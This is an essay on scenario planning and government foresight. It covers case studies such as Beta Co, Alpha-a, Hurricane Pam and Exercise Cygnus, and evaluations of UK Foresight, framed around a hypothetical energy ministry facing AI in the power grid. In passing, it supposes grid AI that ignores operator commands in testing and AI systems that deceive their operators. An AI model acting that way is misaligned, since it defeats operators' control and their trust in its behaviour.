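Bolstering means exaggerating the advantages of the current course and playing down its drawbacks. One Beta Co manager, hired partly to help the company diversify, said that diversifying might not be necessary if the company came to dominate its existing market. In Pritchard's ministry, someone might point out that the grid has never failed for more than a day. Procrastination means putting the decision off. A Beta Co manager said there was "no real rush to adapt", and an energy official might suggest waiting for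 an international standard. Passing the buck means giving the decision to someone else. Beta Co's managers gave it to the board, and the ministry might give it to the cyber agency.

The exercise then made things worse. The managers concluded that new technology would eventually replace their main product, and none of the alternatives they devised worked in every scenario. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues compare the effect to rubbing salt into a wound that had only superficially healed (*Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, 2008).

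More awareness was of little use to Beta Co's managers, who already feared for the company and could see nothing better to do. In the business simulation by Healey and Hodgkinson, players switched strategy when they came to believe in another one, but Beta Co's managers never found one. If every alternative really was worse, continuing may have been the right decision, and the exercise may not have been a failure. But the managers don't seem to have searched very hard. One admitted that they didn't know enough about their main customers' strategic aims.

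### A whisky bottler that changed course

Wright and colleagues compare Beta Co with a whisky bottler in Glasgow, which they call CBC Co. Its managers wanted to bottle 25% more whisky and thought flexibility was their great strength. In the first workshop, they discussed what they had said in interviews, and in the second, an outsider challenged their assumptions. One manager said this had "blown away my 10 years of previous experience". In the third, the managers built scenarios.

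CBC Co's managers came to see their flexibility as a weakness. The company paid for large stocks of empty bottles and labels and kept changing its production schedule to meet late orders, so it was carrying risks for both its suppliers and its customers. The managers proposed to their parent group that the company take charge of the supply chain. Eighteen months later, a director confirmed that it had become the supply chain unit for the whole group. This changed what the organisation did, although the study gives no figures showing that the company became more profitable.

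The researchers wanted to know why these managers had not become defensive, so they sorted quotations from the interviews held before each exercise into categories based on Janis and Mann's theory.

| What the quotation expressed | Beta Co | CBC Co |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the strategy is seriously risky | 12% | 23% |
| Keeping the strategy is not seriously risky | 0% | 40% |
| Changing the strategy is seriously risky | 10% | 0% |
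| Hoping for a better strategy is realistic | 0% | 10% |
| Hoping for a better strategy is unrealistic | 16% | 1% |
| Procrastination | 16% | 2% |
| Bolstering | 11% | 4% |
| Passing the buck | 6% | 7% |

The three defensive responses together make up 33% of the quotations at Beta Co and 13% at CBC Co. Procrastination and bolstering account for the whole difference, since passing the buck was about equally common at both. CBC Co's 13% is only 11 of 84 quotations, and the researchers already knew how both exercises had ended when they sorted the quotations. Some of the statements classed as buck-passing may also have been accurate, because CBC Co belonged to a larger group and, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge, may not have been free to make certain decisions.

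They conclude that CBC Co's managers could face the scenarios because the managers had not yet recognised a dilemma. They think the best time for an exercise is after a team has seen that a threat is serious but before the team becomes defensive, and they note that nobody knows how long this interval lasts. If they are right, an official who has worried about AI for years without a budget to act may resist a scenario more than a colleague who has never thought about the subject. A simpler explanation is that CBC Co had a solution its parent could approve, while Beta Co faced the loss of its main product. The two teams might therefore have behaved differently even if they had been equally open-minded.

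### An exercise that stalled after the interviews

In *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, O'Keefe and Wright report a third case, in which most of the directors withdrew before anyone had written a scenario. The company, Alpha-a, made electronic engine-control units. In January 2005 it planned to raise its capacity from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000, relying heavily on data from one large customer. The investment prospectus predicted that Alpha-a would control 87% of the world market for its type of unit. The customer then changed its forecast seven times in seven months, so the company asked for a scenario exercise to decide how far to expand.

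The facilitators interviewed six directors privately. Five thought the company's current course was endangering its future, and all but the chief executive called the expansion risky. In October the facilitators circulated a 22-page report of anonymous quotations, grouped by topic, which let the directors see how many doubts their colleagues shared. Four of the six, including the chief executive, then dropped out, although seeing these shared doubts might have encouraged them to press for a change.

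The strategy director and the chief technology officer carried on and helped build four scenarios, in which the expansion looked fragile and other options did better. By January 2006 the strategy director and the finance director had left the company, and the chief technology officer and the engineering director had effectively been demoted. The large customer later refused to commit to a contract. Alpha-a halted the expansion and lost about $7 million in equipment deposits. The five doubters had judged the risk well but did not change the decision.

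### Defensiveness, facilitation or politics

Hodgkinson and Wright blame the failure at Beta Co mainly on the team's defensiveness, which they say the chief executive amplified. O'Keefe and Wright say she had a strong need for control and that the exercise undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future. So even at Beta Co, the explanation includes who held power as well as how people coped with stress.

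At Alpha-a, politics seems the better explanation. O'Keefe and Wright find all three defensive responses in the interviews, but some of their examples are weak. For example, they count a director's wish to keep looking for new business opportunities as procrastination. They argue more convincingly that unconscious processes can't account for the inertia, because the pressure for change was obvious to everyone. The directors had stated their doubts clearly in private, so they were not avoiding them. They withdrew after the report had shown the chief executive their disagreement, at a time when the parent company was selling its most profitable division and they had reason to fear for their jobs.

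O'Keefe and Wright draw on Maitlis and Lawrence's research on a failed attempt to form a strategy at a British symphony orchestra. Maitlis and Lawrence argue that such attempts are more likely to fail when the people who matter don't expect to gain from them, or when organisational politics prevents participants from agreeing on what they are discussing. Alpha-a's directors disagreed about whether to expand at all, but the exercise covered only how far to expand.

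The facilitators' choices may also have mattered. O'Keefe and Wright wonder whether they should have withheld the anonymous quotations and gone straight to building scenarios. Anonymity offers little protection in a group of six, because a chief executive who supports a project and reads page after page of doubts about it can work out that they came from the other five.

The dispute is hard to settle from these accounts, because George Wright is an author of all three and each was written by facilitators, who have an obvious interest in blaming a client's psychology. To their credit, they published their failures, while most of the literature consists of success stories, which *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls extremely weak evidence. In *Scenario planning as strategic activity*, Bowman and MacKay propose studying scenario planning as something people do in a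 particular setting, rather than focusing on how managers think.

Inertia can also arise without stress or office politics. Burt and Nair (2020), in *Rigidities of imagination in scenario planning*, describe a "competency trap", in which an organisation gets better at whatever it repeats and so has more reason to repeat it. For example, a ministry that has handled ten power cuts by telephoning the supplier has become good at it, and so has more reason to do the same in the next one. Burt and Nair followed a Scotch whisky maker for two years and concluded that foresight came from relaxing old assumptions rather than from learning new things.

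These explanations can all be true of different groups. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, borrow a comparison with gunpowder, which explodes only in the right conditions, and note that little academic evidence identifies the conditions in which scenario planning works. Organisers could learn more by comparing what people say in private with what they say in front of their superiors. If Pritchard's colleagues play down the blackout even in a confidential interview, they are probably defensive or unconvinced. If they call it a serious danger in private but say nothing in front of the head of the ministry, politics is the more likely obstacle. To test the facilitators' role, organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the teams the interview quotations before the scenarios and start the other half with the scenarios.

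### What interviews can reveal beforehand

The facilitators used the same seven questions in all three cases. They asked about:

- the person's background and current role
- three issues facing the organisation over the next decade on which they would most like information
- how those issues would develop in a good future
- how they would develop in a bad one
- landmark events in the organisation's history
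- major decisions ahead
- the person's own epitaph

The answers can show whether people already see a threat, whether they believe in any alternative and whether they agree with their chief. If Pritchard's colleagues say that AI in the grid is dangerous, that manual controls would cost too much and that the finance ministry should decide, their case resembles Beta Co's. A dramatic blackout scene would mostly repeat what they already fear, so the organisers could instead bring several affordable measures for the team to test against the scenarios. The organisers should also check whether the finance ministry really has to decide before they call this passing the buck.

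Wright and colleagues say that facilitators can use such interviews to judge a team's readiness "with reasonable confidence". Two cases, analysed afterwards, don't justify that much confidence. Looking back at Alpha-a, O'Keefe and Wright were unsure whether they could have predicted the outcome. The directors had seemed open to the process because they had volunteered and agreed to let the facilitators record them.

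Even a fairly good test would give many false warnings if resistance is uncommon, and O'Keefe and Wright call the Alpha-a case exceptional in their experience. Suppose that one team in ten resists, and that interviews flag 80% of those teams but also 20% of the others. Among 100 teams, the interviews would flag 8 resistant teams and 18 willing ones, so about 69% of the warnings would be wrong. An organiser who cancelled after every warning would mostly turn away willing teams, whereas adding options to the programme or keeping quotations confidential takes little effort. To learn the true error rates, someone who is not running the exercises could read the interviews, write down a prediction for each team and compare the predictions with the results of several dozen sessions.

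## Whether new awareness lasts in an organisation

A ministry can accept an unwelcome scenario and stop paying attention to it within a year. The officials who attended the exercise may forget what they learned, or change jobs and take that knowledge with them. They may also remember it but never act on it because daily work takes up their time. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A refresher session, for example, does not help an official who remembers the lessons but has no budget to act on them.

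### Forgetting, leaving and being too busy

Hardly anyone has measured how quickly people forget a scenario exercise. *Learning Through Scenario Planning* (Balarezo, 2015) points out that much of the scenario planning literature relies on stand-alone workshops, although research on organisational change suggests that people tend to return to old patterns after a one-off intervention.

An organiser would be wrong to treat all fading of awareness as failure, because it can make a participant's estimate more accurate. Suppose Joan Pritchard's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused blackout rose from 2% to 30% during the exercise, then fell to 12% six months later. If the true chance is 4%, her error has shrunk from 26 percentage points to 8. If it is 25%, her error has grown from 5 points to 13.

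When informed people leave, what remains depends on where else the organisation keeps its knowledge. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson's 1991 theory of organisational memory lists several places besides people's heads, including culture, standard procedures, job roles and outside archives. Staff turnover will erode a lesson that exists only in people's heads. Suppose twelve officials attend an exercise and a fifth of the posts change hands every year. After three years, about six of the twelve will still be in post (12 × 0.8³ ≈ 6.1). If two-thirds of the twelve still remember the main finding, a survey that traces them to their new jobs will find eight who do, but only about four of those will still work where the knowledge is needed.

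In his attention-based view of the firm, published in 1997, William Ocasio argued that what an organisation does depends on which issues its decision-makers attend to. Their attention depends on their situation, which is shaped by how the organisation's rules, resources and relationships channel issues into particular meetings and procedures. Pritchard's board might discuss eight items a month and start with those that have deadlines. Every member could worry about AI in the grid and the board might still never discuss it, because a blackout that may never happen has no deadline and more urgent items could crowd it out.

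### One insight in four stages

In 1999, the management scholars Mary Crossan, Henry Lane and Roderick White described how an individual's insight becomes part of an organisation. Their 4I framework has four stages: intuiting, interpreting, integrating and institutionalising. The table traces one of Pritchard's insights through these stages.

| Stage | What happens to the insight | How the ministry could lose it |
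|---|---|---|
| Intuiting (one person) | During the exercise, Pritchard notices that the engineers who could run the grid by hand have retired | The next scripted message arrives before she writes it down |
| Interpreting (one person, then colleagues) | She works out, and tells a colleague, that switching off the AI could itself cause a blackout | The colleague hears a staffing problem and sends it to personnel |
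| Integrating (the group) | Her team and the grid operator agree to train a manual crew | Each expects the other to pay |
| Institutionalising (the organisation) | The ministry makes a yearly manual drill a condition of the operator's licence | The condition is still a draft when she changes jobs |

Learning also passes from the organisation back to its members. A recruit who has never heard of the exercise will take part in the drill because the licence requires it. Action can then continue after awareness has faded, which is useful but carries a risk. People who no longer know why the drill exists may cut it as a waste of money, or keep it long after the grid has changed.

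Balarezo and two co-authors used the framework to find where insights stalled at Novozymes, a Danish maker of industrial enzymes that runs a scenario process every year. Balarezo observed the process between December 2011 and April 2014 and interviewed 22 people who had taken part. The director of the process said that the team included only scenarios it could quantify, which excluded new markets and technologies whose size nobody could estimate. In 2012, only six of the 50 pages sent to executives dealt with scenarios and new developments outside the company, and three of those were in an appendix. The presentation typically took an hour.

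One director recalled that staff had noticed headhunters approaching the company's production employees on behalf of a competitor. The staff worked out how the competitor would enter the market and sent their analysis to very senior people in the company, but nobody called a meeting about it. By the director's account, the company did nothing, and the competitor entered the market exactly as the staff had predicted.

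Other insights lasted, and executives used the scenarios to adjust production capacity and investment plans, which the company already had procedures for. This fits Ocasio's theory, but evidence from one company isn't enough to establish it. A director may also remember a correct prediction better than several wrong ones, and Novozymes funded the research. After a new chief executive arrived, the company created a strategy centre and a team to follow up on performance, but most of the people driving the performance changes had left by the time Balarezo finished writing.

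### Few studies go back to participants

Balarezo and Bo Nielsen reviewed 137 articles for *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* and found that researchers had concentrated on scenarios and how to build them, leaving the effects over time unexplored. The existing follow-ups are of limited help. Wright and colleagues heard from the whisky bottler's director after eighteen months, but that was only one company. The researchers who asked people to imagine having cable television checked subscriptions two to six weeks later, but they had studied doorstep conversations, which are very different from scenario exercises.

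The longest follow-up comes from Oxford. In *The value produced in lending strategic problems as live cases*, Bhatti, Ramirez and Athanasopoulou (2023) surveyed 26 organisations that had lent real strategic problems, over nine years, to a one-week course in scenario planning, and 22 replied. Executives on the course built the scenarios. The lenders presented their problem on Monday, joined a call on Wednesday and came back on Friday to assess the results.

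The lenders rated how much they had expected each of 13 benefits and how much they had obtained it. For ten of the 13, fewer lenders had obtained the benefit at least "somewhat" than had expected to. Across all 13, the share of ratings that were at least "somewhat" fell from 69% for expected benefits to 60% for obtained ones. Since the lenders gave both ratings from memory in one sitting, disappointment may have affected what they remembered expecting. The researchers' statistical test also treated the 286 ratings as independent, although each lender gave 13 ratings for expected benefits and 13 for obtained ones.

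Twenty of the 22 lenders who replied to the survey, or 91%, said the experience had helped their organisation. Bhatti and colleagues explain that the other four were missing because the company or division had closed, or the person had changed jobs or left. Awareness is especially likely to disappear in these circumstances. Depending on those four, the true share could be anywhere from 77% to 92%. The survey also can't show whether benefits lasted, because nobody had asked the same questions when the course ended.

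A few lenders described lasting changes. One large non-profit said the scenarios had encouraged it to set up a dedicated team. A small charity found the course content unhelpful, but an idea from a later scenario day with the teaching staff became central to its next three-year strategy. For that charity, the follow-up seems to have mattered more than the original exercise. Bhatti and colleagues helped design and run the course, so an outside evaluation would be useful.

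A better study would question the original participants after six months and two years, along with whoever then holds their old posts. If the participants remember the scenario but their successors have never heard of it, the organisation is losing awareness through staff turnover. Reminders are unlikely to help if the successors know the scenario well but have done nothing in response.

### Hurricane Pam before Katrina

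When a disaster resembles an earlier exercise, investigators can sometimes trace what happened to the lessons. In July 2004, thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, American federal, state and local officials took part in Hurricane Pam, a planning exercise about a catastrophic hurricane in south-east Louisiana.

The planners had thought about many of the right problems. According to Mother Jones' *remembering hurricane pam* (2005), they covered search and rescue, medical supplies and how to support shelters for 100 days, and they estimated that 100,000 people in New Orleans would not have cars. A Select Committee of the House of Representatives concluded that the exercise reflected recognition of the danger at all levels of government. As Katrina approached, FEMA still had Pam in mind and warned in internal slides that the hurricane's effects could be worse than those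 in the exercise.

The Senate's inquiry report, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that the exercise had foreshadowed most of the storm's effects, but that the plans drafted from early 2005 onwards were incomplete when the hurricane hit. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) quotes Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, on what went wrong. FEMA reduced the funding, so the organisers dropped a simulated evacuation and used a less severe storm than the states had wanted. They also postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, and produced no further planning documents before Katrina.

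State and local officials replied that they had used ideas from the exercise, and that doing so had reduced the harm. The Senate inquiry partly agreed, finding that some officials had applied concepts from the drafts with some success in critical parts of the response. Officials have an interest in defending their work, and nobody knows how the response would have gone without Pam. Even so, the incomplete plan was evidently of some use to people who had read it. In terms of the 4I framework, the lessons had reached groups of officials, but the government hadn't built enough of them into finished plans by the time the storm came.

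### Exercise Cygnus before Covid-19

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, Britain's rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, in October 2016. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved nations, local emergency partnerships and prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organisers drew 22 lessons, including that the health service, social care and the system for handling deaths could not expand quickly enough. They also noticed that participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. That pandemic was mild for most people, so those memories were a poor guide to a severe one.

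The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes what the government did with these lessons. In February 2017, the prime minister, Theresa May, told a ministerial committee that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country was badly prepared. The ministers agreed to consider different kinds of pandemic, more radical ways to control transmission, and whether non-essential workers should stay at home. Officials included none of the three in the work plan they drew up two months later.

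A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was responsible for carrying out the plan. By August 2017, a senior official was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources. The ministerial committee did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The board's next meeting was on 23 January 2020. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

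In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. The no-deal preparations contributed to the delay, but the work was already late and the Inquiry concluded that it would have missed its deadline anyway. Such interruptions were common. One official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had made the Cabinet Office reorder its priorities.

The exercise did have some benefits, however. By January 2020, officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some work on managing excess deaths. In Scotland, 14 of the 22 recommendations were complete when the pandemic began. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that the no-deal preparations had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. The Inquiry acknowledged benefits such as larger stocks of critical medicines, but described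 a system that had to stop preparing for one emergency to prepare for another.

Completing all 22 lessons would also have left a large gap, because Cygnus didn't let participants practise stopping the virus from spreading, and no British exercise before Covid-19 rehearsed mass testing or lockdowns. The Inquiry is probably right that acting on past exercises would have left the country far better prepared, since hospitals and care homes need spare capacity in any severe pandemic, but it made this judgement with hindsight.

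### Leaders who looked too far ahead

Urgent business drew attention away from the future in Britain, but the reverse can also happen. For *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* (hyperopia means long-sightedness), MacKay and colleagues studied a British defence contractor they call Defenserve for 18 months in 2010 and 2011. The leaders of a site with about 1,200 staff were skilled scenario planners with clear views of the company's future five to fifty years ahead, but they took little interest in its daily work.

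More than 80% of the site's strategic initiatives had failed in the previous decade, and staffing costs were about 25% over budget. Managers committed the company to ten-year targets without working out whether it could meet them, and gave projects too few resources in their first year. These habits persisted even though leaders changed every two or three years, because newcomers quickly adopted them.

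The case doesn't show that scenario planning caused the trouble. MacKay and colleagues say they can't tell whether it made the leaders long-sighted or whether long-sighted leaders chose it, and suspect each encouraged the other. There are other explanations, since half of the leaders had come from the armed forces and many expected staff simply to follow orders. The researchers also give no failure rate for similar companies that don't use scenarios.

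Their historical comparison is even weaker, because it concerns leaders who relied on a single optimistic view of the future, which scenario planning is supposed to prevent. The leaders of British Aluminium, many of whom had government or military backgrounds, expected the state to keep supporting the company. They agreed to a power contract based on optimistic forecasts for a new nuclear station, and the resulting costs forced their smelter to close after ten years.

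The warning is still reasonable, because attention is limited. If Pritchard's ministry spends every away day on AI systems that might deceive their operators in 2040, it may neglect the faulty software that runs the grid today. MacKay and colleagues suggest appointing a devil's advocate and combining planning tools that cover different periods, but they did not test either.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

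Repeating an exercise helps to offset forgetting and staff turnover. If a fifth of posts change hands each year, 80% of the officials in post will have attended an exercise held a year ago, but only about half will have attended one held three years ago. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. But it also found that British exercises between 2003 and 2016 kept identifying the same weaknesses in testing, isolation and hospital capacity, which the government kept failing to fix. The Inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become ends in themselves.

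Naming an owner for each action gives somebody a reason to follow up. In February 2016, British health officials ran Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS. It produced 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had handled its own outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed either of these two. The Inquiry wants an action plan published within six months of each exercise, stating which body will take each step. That seems sensible, but the Readiness Board shows that an owner without staff or money can leave ministers with false reassurance. Assigning an action to a post rather than a person is also safer, because the duty then passes to a successor.

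Monitoring warning signs can keep a scenario relevant after the exercise. Balarezo and Nielsen make active monitoring the last step of scenario planning because it links one round to the next. In the grid scenario, the ministry could count the engineers qualified to run the system by hand and record every case in which the AI ignored a command during testing. The evidence is again mixed. Novozymes' staff noticed the headhunters and correctly interpreted their presence, but the company had no meeting where that knowledge would lead to a decision.

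A trigger rule connects the sign to a response. For example, if the number of qualified engineers falls below twelve, the grid operator must start a training course within 30 days. Such a rule would work even if everyone who attended the exercise had left. None of these studies tests trigger rules. However, the European officials in RAND's exercises had no agreed thresholds for an AI crisis and lost time debating whether they were in one. A false alarm can also trigger a rule, so the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse. A rule also covers only the dangers people foresaw when they wrote it, which was the weakness of Britain's influenza strategy.

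Governments could apply the same idea to neglect by requiring the chair of a readiness board that has not met for six months to explain why to Parliament. That rule would have exposed the gap in 2019, while there was still some time to act. The Inquiry's own proposal is slower, with governments reporting to their legislatures at least every three years on the risks they face and their progress.

A government could test one of these remedies by randomly choosing half of the actions from its exercises and assigning each to a named post, with a deadline and an automatic report to a minister if the deadline is missed. To reliably detect a rise in the completion rate from Cygnus's 36% to 60%, the test would need about 64 actions in each half. That is the output of roughly six exercises the size of Cygnus, and the test would need more if actions from the same exercise tend to succeed or fail together.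 Officials can mark an action as complete by writing a document that nobody uses, so the evaluators should check in a later exercise whether the completed actions work.

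## What evaluations of government foresight programmes found

Nobody can randomly choose which governments run a foresight programme, though an evaluator can randomly choose which officials attend an exercise first. No country is identical to Britain except for lacking a Government Office for Science, so comparing countries is a poor substitute for a randomised trial. *Impact of technology foresight* (Cassingena Harper, 2013), a review for the British foundation Nesta, describes a survey in which countries with stronger foresight also tended to perform better at innovation. But rich countries can afford both good laboratories and foresight units, so the correlation doesn't show that one led to the other.

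The effects are also slow to appear. Hungary ran a national technology foresight programme from 1997 to 2001. Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010) recount in *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* that an international panel evaluated it in 2004 and found that the government had carried out few of the programme's recommendations. In 2007, too late for the panel to consider, the government approved its first strategy for science, technology and innovation, which referred explicitly to the programme's visions of the future. Evaluators elsewhere reported even sooner, about a year after the programmes ended in Sweden and Malta and while the programme was still running in Britain.

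Foresight often reaches policy through people who would have influenced it anyway. Havas and colleagues point out that the experts who lead foresight projects often also advise ministries. A ministry that adopts an idea from a foresight report may have heard it earlier from one of these experts, outside the project.

Evidence for an evaluation can be hard to collect. In the second cycle of the British programme, the sponsors first wanted an evaluation based on indicators, but they settled for a softer approach because the participants were unpaid volunteers who might object to intrusive questions.

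### Contribution analysis, step by step

Contribution analysis is a method for judging whether a programme probably helped cause a change when nobody can observe what would have happened without it. John Mayne created the method, which has six steps. According to BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, it aims for a plausible conclusion supported by evidence and reasoning, with a stated level of confidence.

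Suppose Joan Pritchard's energy ministry holds a workshop in March on the Government Office for Science's AI scenarios, and a year later it requires grid operators to train crews to run the grid by hand. The foresight team would like some of the credit for that requirement.

The evaluator first chooses an exact question. She asks whether the workshop helped bring about the training requirement, because "Was the workshop useful?" is too vague. She then writes down each step by which the workshop could have led to the requirement, along with other explanations for each step.

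| Link in the causal path | Evidence for it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials worked through the scenarios | Attendance list, notes from the day | They signed in and left at the coffee break |
| They came to see lost manual skills as a danger | Surveys before and after, with a comparison group | A blackout abroad was in the news |
| The board discussed the danger | Dated minutes | The regulator had already put it on the agenda |
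| The ministry wrote the requirement in response | Successive drafts, interviews with the drafters | The grid operators had asked for it |

The third step is to gather the existing evidence, and the fourth is to assemble it into an account and look for the weakest link. The attendance list shows that Pritchard and two board members were there all day, and the minutes show that the board discussed manual skills in June. But nobody remembers who first proposed the requirement. In the fifth step, the evaluator looks for more evidence on that point and finds a January draft, written at an operator's request two months before the workshop.

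In the sixth step, she therefore revises her account. The scenarios did not start the policy, but according to the June minutes, a board member used one to argue for a yearly drill instead of a single course, and the final version includes the drill. This contribution is smaller than the foresight team hoped for, but the evidence for it is much better.

TASO's *Contribution analysis* lists Mayne's conditions for a credible claim that a programme contributed to a result. There must be a reasoned account of how the programme would work, its staff must have carried out the planned activities, and evidence must support the expected chain of results. The evaluator must also assess other influences, and either show that they made no significant difference or acknowledge their share in the result.

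Some kinds of evidence are far more useful than others. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% belief that the scenarios contributed. She then learns that officials praised the workshop. If officials praise 90% of workshops that contribute to a policy and 80% of those that don't, her belief should barely change:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

She might instead find a passage from the scenarios in a draft that predates the board's decision. If such passages turn up in 40% of cases where scenarios contributed and 5% of cases where they didn't, her confidence that the scenarios contributed should rise to 77%. These percentages are invented, and a real evaluator would have to guess at them, but praise is weak evidence on any reasonable guess because people also praise workshops that change nothing.

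Contribution analysis doesn't show how large a contribution was, or whether the resulting policy was a good one. An evaluator can also stop looking for rival explanations once she has a story that her client likes. It helps to write down the causal path before the programme starts, when nobody yet knows which story would be flattering. Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, note that evaluators have applied the method in more and more kinds of settings. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* adds that practice now varies so much that people are unsure which claims the method can support.

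### The PREST evaluation

The British government began its national foresight programme in the 1990s. According to a UK Parliament briefing, the first cycle cost over £6 million in staff time and consultancy, and the time participants gave was probably worth more than that. *Assessing the impact of the UK's evolving national foresight programme* (Georghiou, Keenan and Miles, 2010) describes how the programme began as a broad effort to set research priorities and build networks. By its third cycle, which started in 2002, it had become a set of separate scientific projects for departments across government.

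PREST, a research institute at the University of Manchester, evaluated the third cycle and reported in 2006. It drew on evidence from stakeholders and the teams that ran the projects, and sorted effects by how soon they could appear. The immediate effects were greater recognition of each topic and new combinations of experts and officials. Intermediate effects included recommendations and networks of people prepared to act on them. The ultimate effects were changes to government policy and to the research that public bodies and industry funded.

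PREST concluded that the programme had "directly informed national policies and programmes". In the examples that Havas and colleagues take from its report, the projects' influence was uneven. The environment ministry used the flooding project heavily in its long-term strategy, and the Treasury acknowledged the project's importance in its 2004 spending review. A project on online trust and crime contributed to the official definition of fraud, but some interviewees thought a change of minister had limited or delayed its influence. A project on the electromagnetic spectrum influenced calls for research proposals, but those calls attracted fewer responses than expected.

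In the public sector, foresight mostly added work to existing programmes rather than creating new ones. PREST could say much less about companies, because they were less involved in this cycle and do not publish their internal plans. Its evidence about them therefore consisted of anecdotes from participants who had found the events interesting.

### The LSE review of eight projects

Two years later, the government's Foresight unit commissioned a team from the London School of Economics (LSE) to review eight projects. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008) held about fifty interviews with researchers and users for *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* and surveyed professionals online. They also looked for evidence that had not been produced for the evaluation. They searched the press, and they searched government, university and other websites for references to each project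 and coded the results.

They found a wide range of effects, with two projects well ahead of the rest.

| Project | Notable effect reported | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding (2004) | A new government strategy and more money for flood defences | Serious floods in 2000 and 2007 also put pressure on ministers |
| Obesity (2007) | A national obesity strategy three months later | The health department was already working on the subject |
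| Infectious diseases (2006) | £1.5 million for a handheld device to diagnose plant and animal diseases | The evidence comes largely from people involved in the work |
| Brain science and drugs (2005) | References on many government websites | Interviews revealed no specific change in policy |
| Transport infrastructure (2006) | A researcher said the transport department had used the scenarios in its planning | The reviewers found nobody at the department who could confirm it |
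| Electromagnetic spectrum (2004) | Possible use by the defence ministry | The reviewers rated its effects as low or uncertain |

The flooding project is the best evidence that government foresight can influence decisions. It was the only project for which Dunleavy and colleagues found "unmistakeable evidence" of a significant part in changing the Treasury's budgets. However, they describe its influence in two different ways. In a list of the project's effects, they say it led the Treasury to raise flood spending from £500 million to £800 million a year, but in their summary they report civil servants saying that it "partially influenced" the decision. The second description is easier to defend, because the Treasury had also seen the damage floods could do.

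The obesity strategy came so soon after the foresight report that officials must have started work on it earlier. The project could still have influenced the strategy, since its leaders also chaired and guided the panels that oversaw the strategy, but the important contribution may have come from those people rather than from the report. The most influential projects finished just before major government strategies. Good timing may make foresight effective, but a department that is about to act is also more likely to welcome a project on the subject.

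The transport project shows the value of asking both researchers and officials. Researchers were positive about the project, and some described pilot schemes with local councils. But the reviewers found no mention of it on any council's website, and one senior council official called it "a bit of a five minute wonder". The transport department may still have used the scenarios, because the officials who used them could have changed jobs by 2008. The department had also committed about £1.6 million to a joint research programme on a related subject.

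Web references are a rough measure of use. Councils seemed to have done little more than post the flooding report on their sites. The business department, which housed the programme, referred to foresight more often than any other department. Dunleavy and colleagues also found far more references to the flooding project than to a report on flood defences by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. But the flooding report had been out for four years, and the audit report for less than one.

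Effects on academic life were easier to find. Researchers gained grants, publications and access to senior officials. The health department paid nearly £800,000 a year for a National Obesity Observatory, which one academic said would have been difficult to set up without the project. These benefits make the survey harder to interpret, because most respondents were academics from science and technology. They rated the programme's influence on central government at 5.2 out of 7, although 27% said they weren't sure about it. People who had gained a grant or a useful contact had reason to think well of the programme, and many had never worked in a government department.

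Outside government and universities, charities used the reports to support their campaigns, and a flood forum worked with insurers on incentives for householders to prepare for floods. Effects on companies were uneven, and few members of the public had heard of the programme.

The flooding project cost about £1 million over 18 months, compared with about £320,000 for a typical National Audit Office study. One senior official admitted that the department would have been less enthusiastic if it had been paying. Still, if the project was responsible for even 1% of the extra £300 million a year, it directed £3 million a year to flood defences. An evaluator would also need to know how much damage the extra spending prevented before calling that good value.

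### An early project on AI

Cognitive Systems, the earliest of the eight projects and the closest to AI, brought together neuroscientists and computer scientists to consider what each field could learn from the other. It helped shape later research programmes, including a network on human memory that received about £60,000 from a research council. Dunleavy and colleagues struggled to find any specific, major effect on government, and one researcher described working far from "the corridors of power".

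According to PREST, the project was not meant to influence policy directly, except on research, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. In the early 2000s, a minister who asked what to do about advanced AI would probably have received background reading rather than policy advice.

The Government Office for Science's current AI scenarios have a more practical purpose, since departments are supposed to work out what each future would mean for their policies. An evaluator could use the LSE team's methods to check whether they do. A web search would find the departments that cite the scenarios, and interviews could then show which of them tested a policy against the scenarios. The most useful question might be which policy a department changed or dropped because the policy failed in one of the futures. The office could ask departments to record their plans before it next updates the scenarios,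 which would give the evaluator a baseline that PREST and the LSE team lacked.

A consultant told the LSE reviewers that "reading other people's scenarios is notoriously boring". They suggested involving future users much more closely in building the scenarios, so that the scenarios address choices those users face. But involvement could make officials less willing to criticise the result, so somebody who took no part should check it.

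### Evaluations in other countries

Two reviews of Sweden's second technology foresight programme show that findings about a programme's influence depend heavily on the standard of proof. The programme ended in 2004, and outside evaluators reported the next year. Cassingena Harper's review credits the programme with a major shift in national research policy towards applied work. Havas and colleagues, citing the same evaluation, report little sign of direct influence on political decisions.

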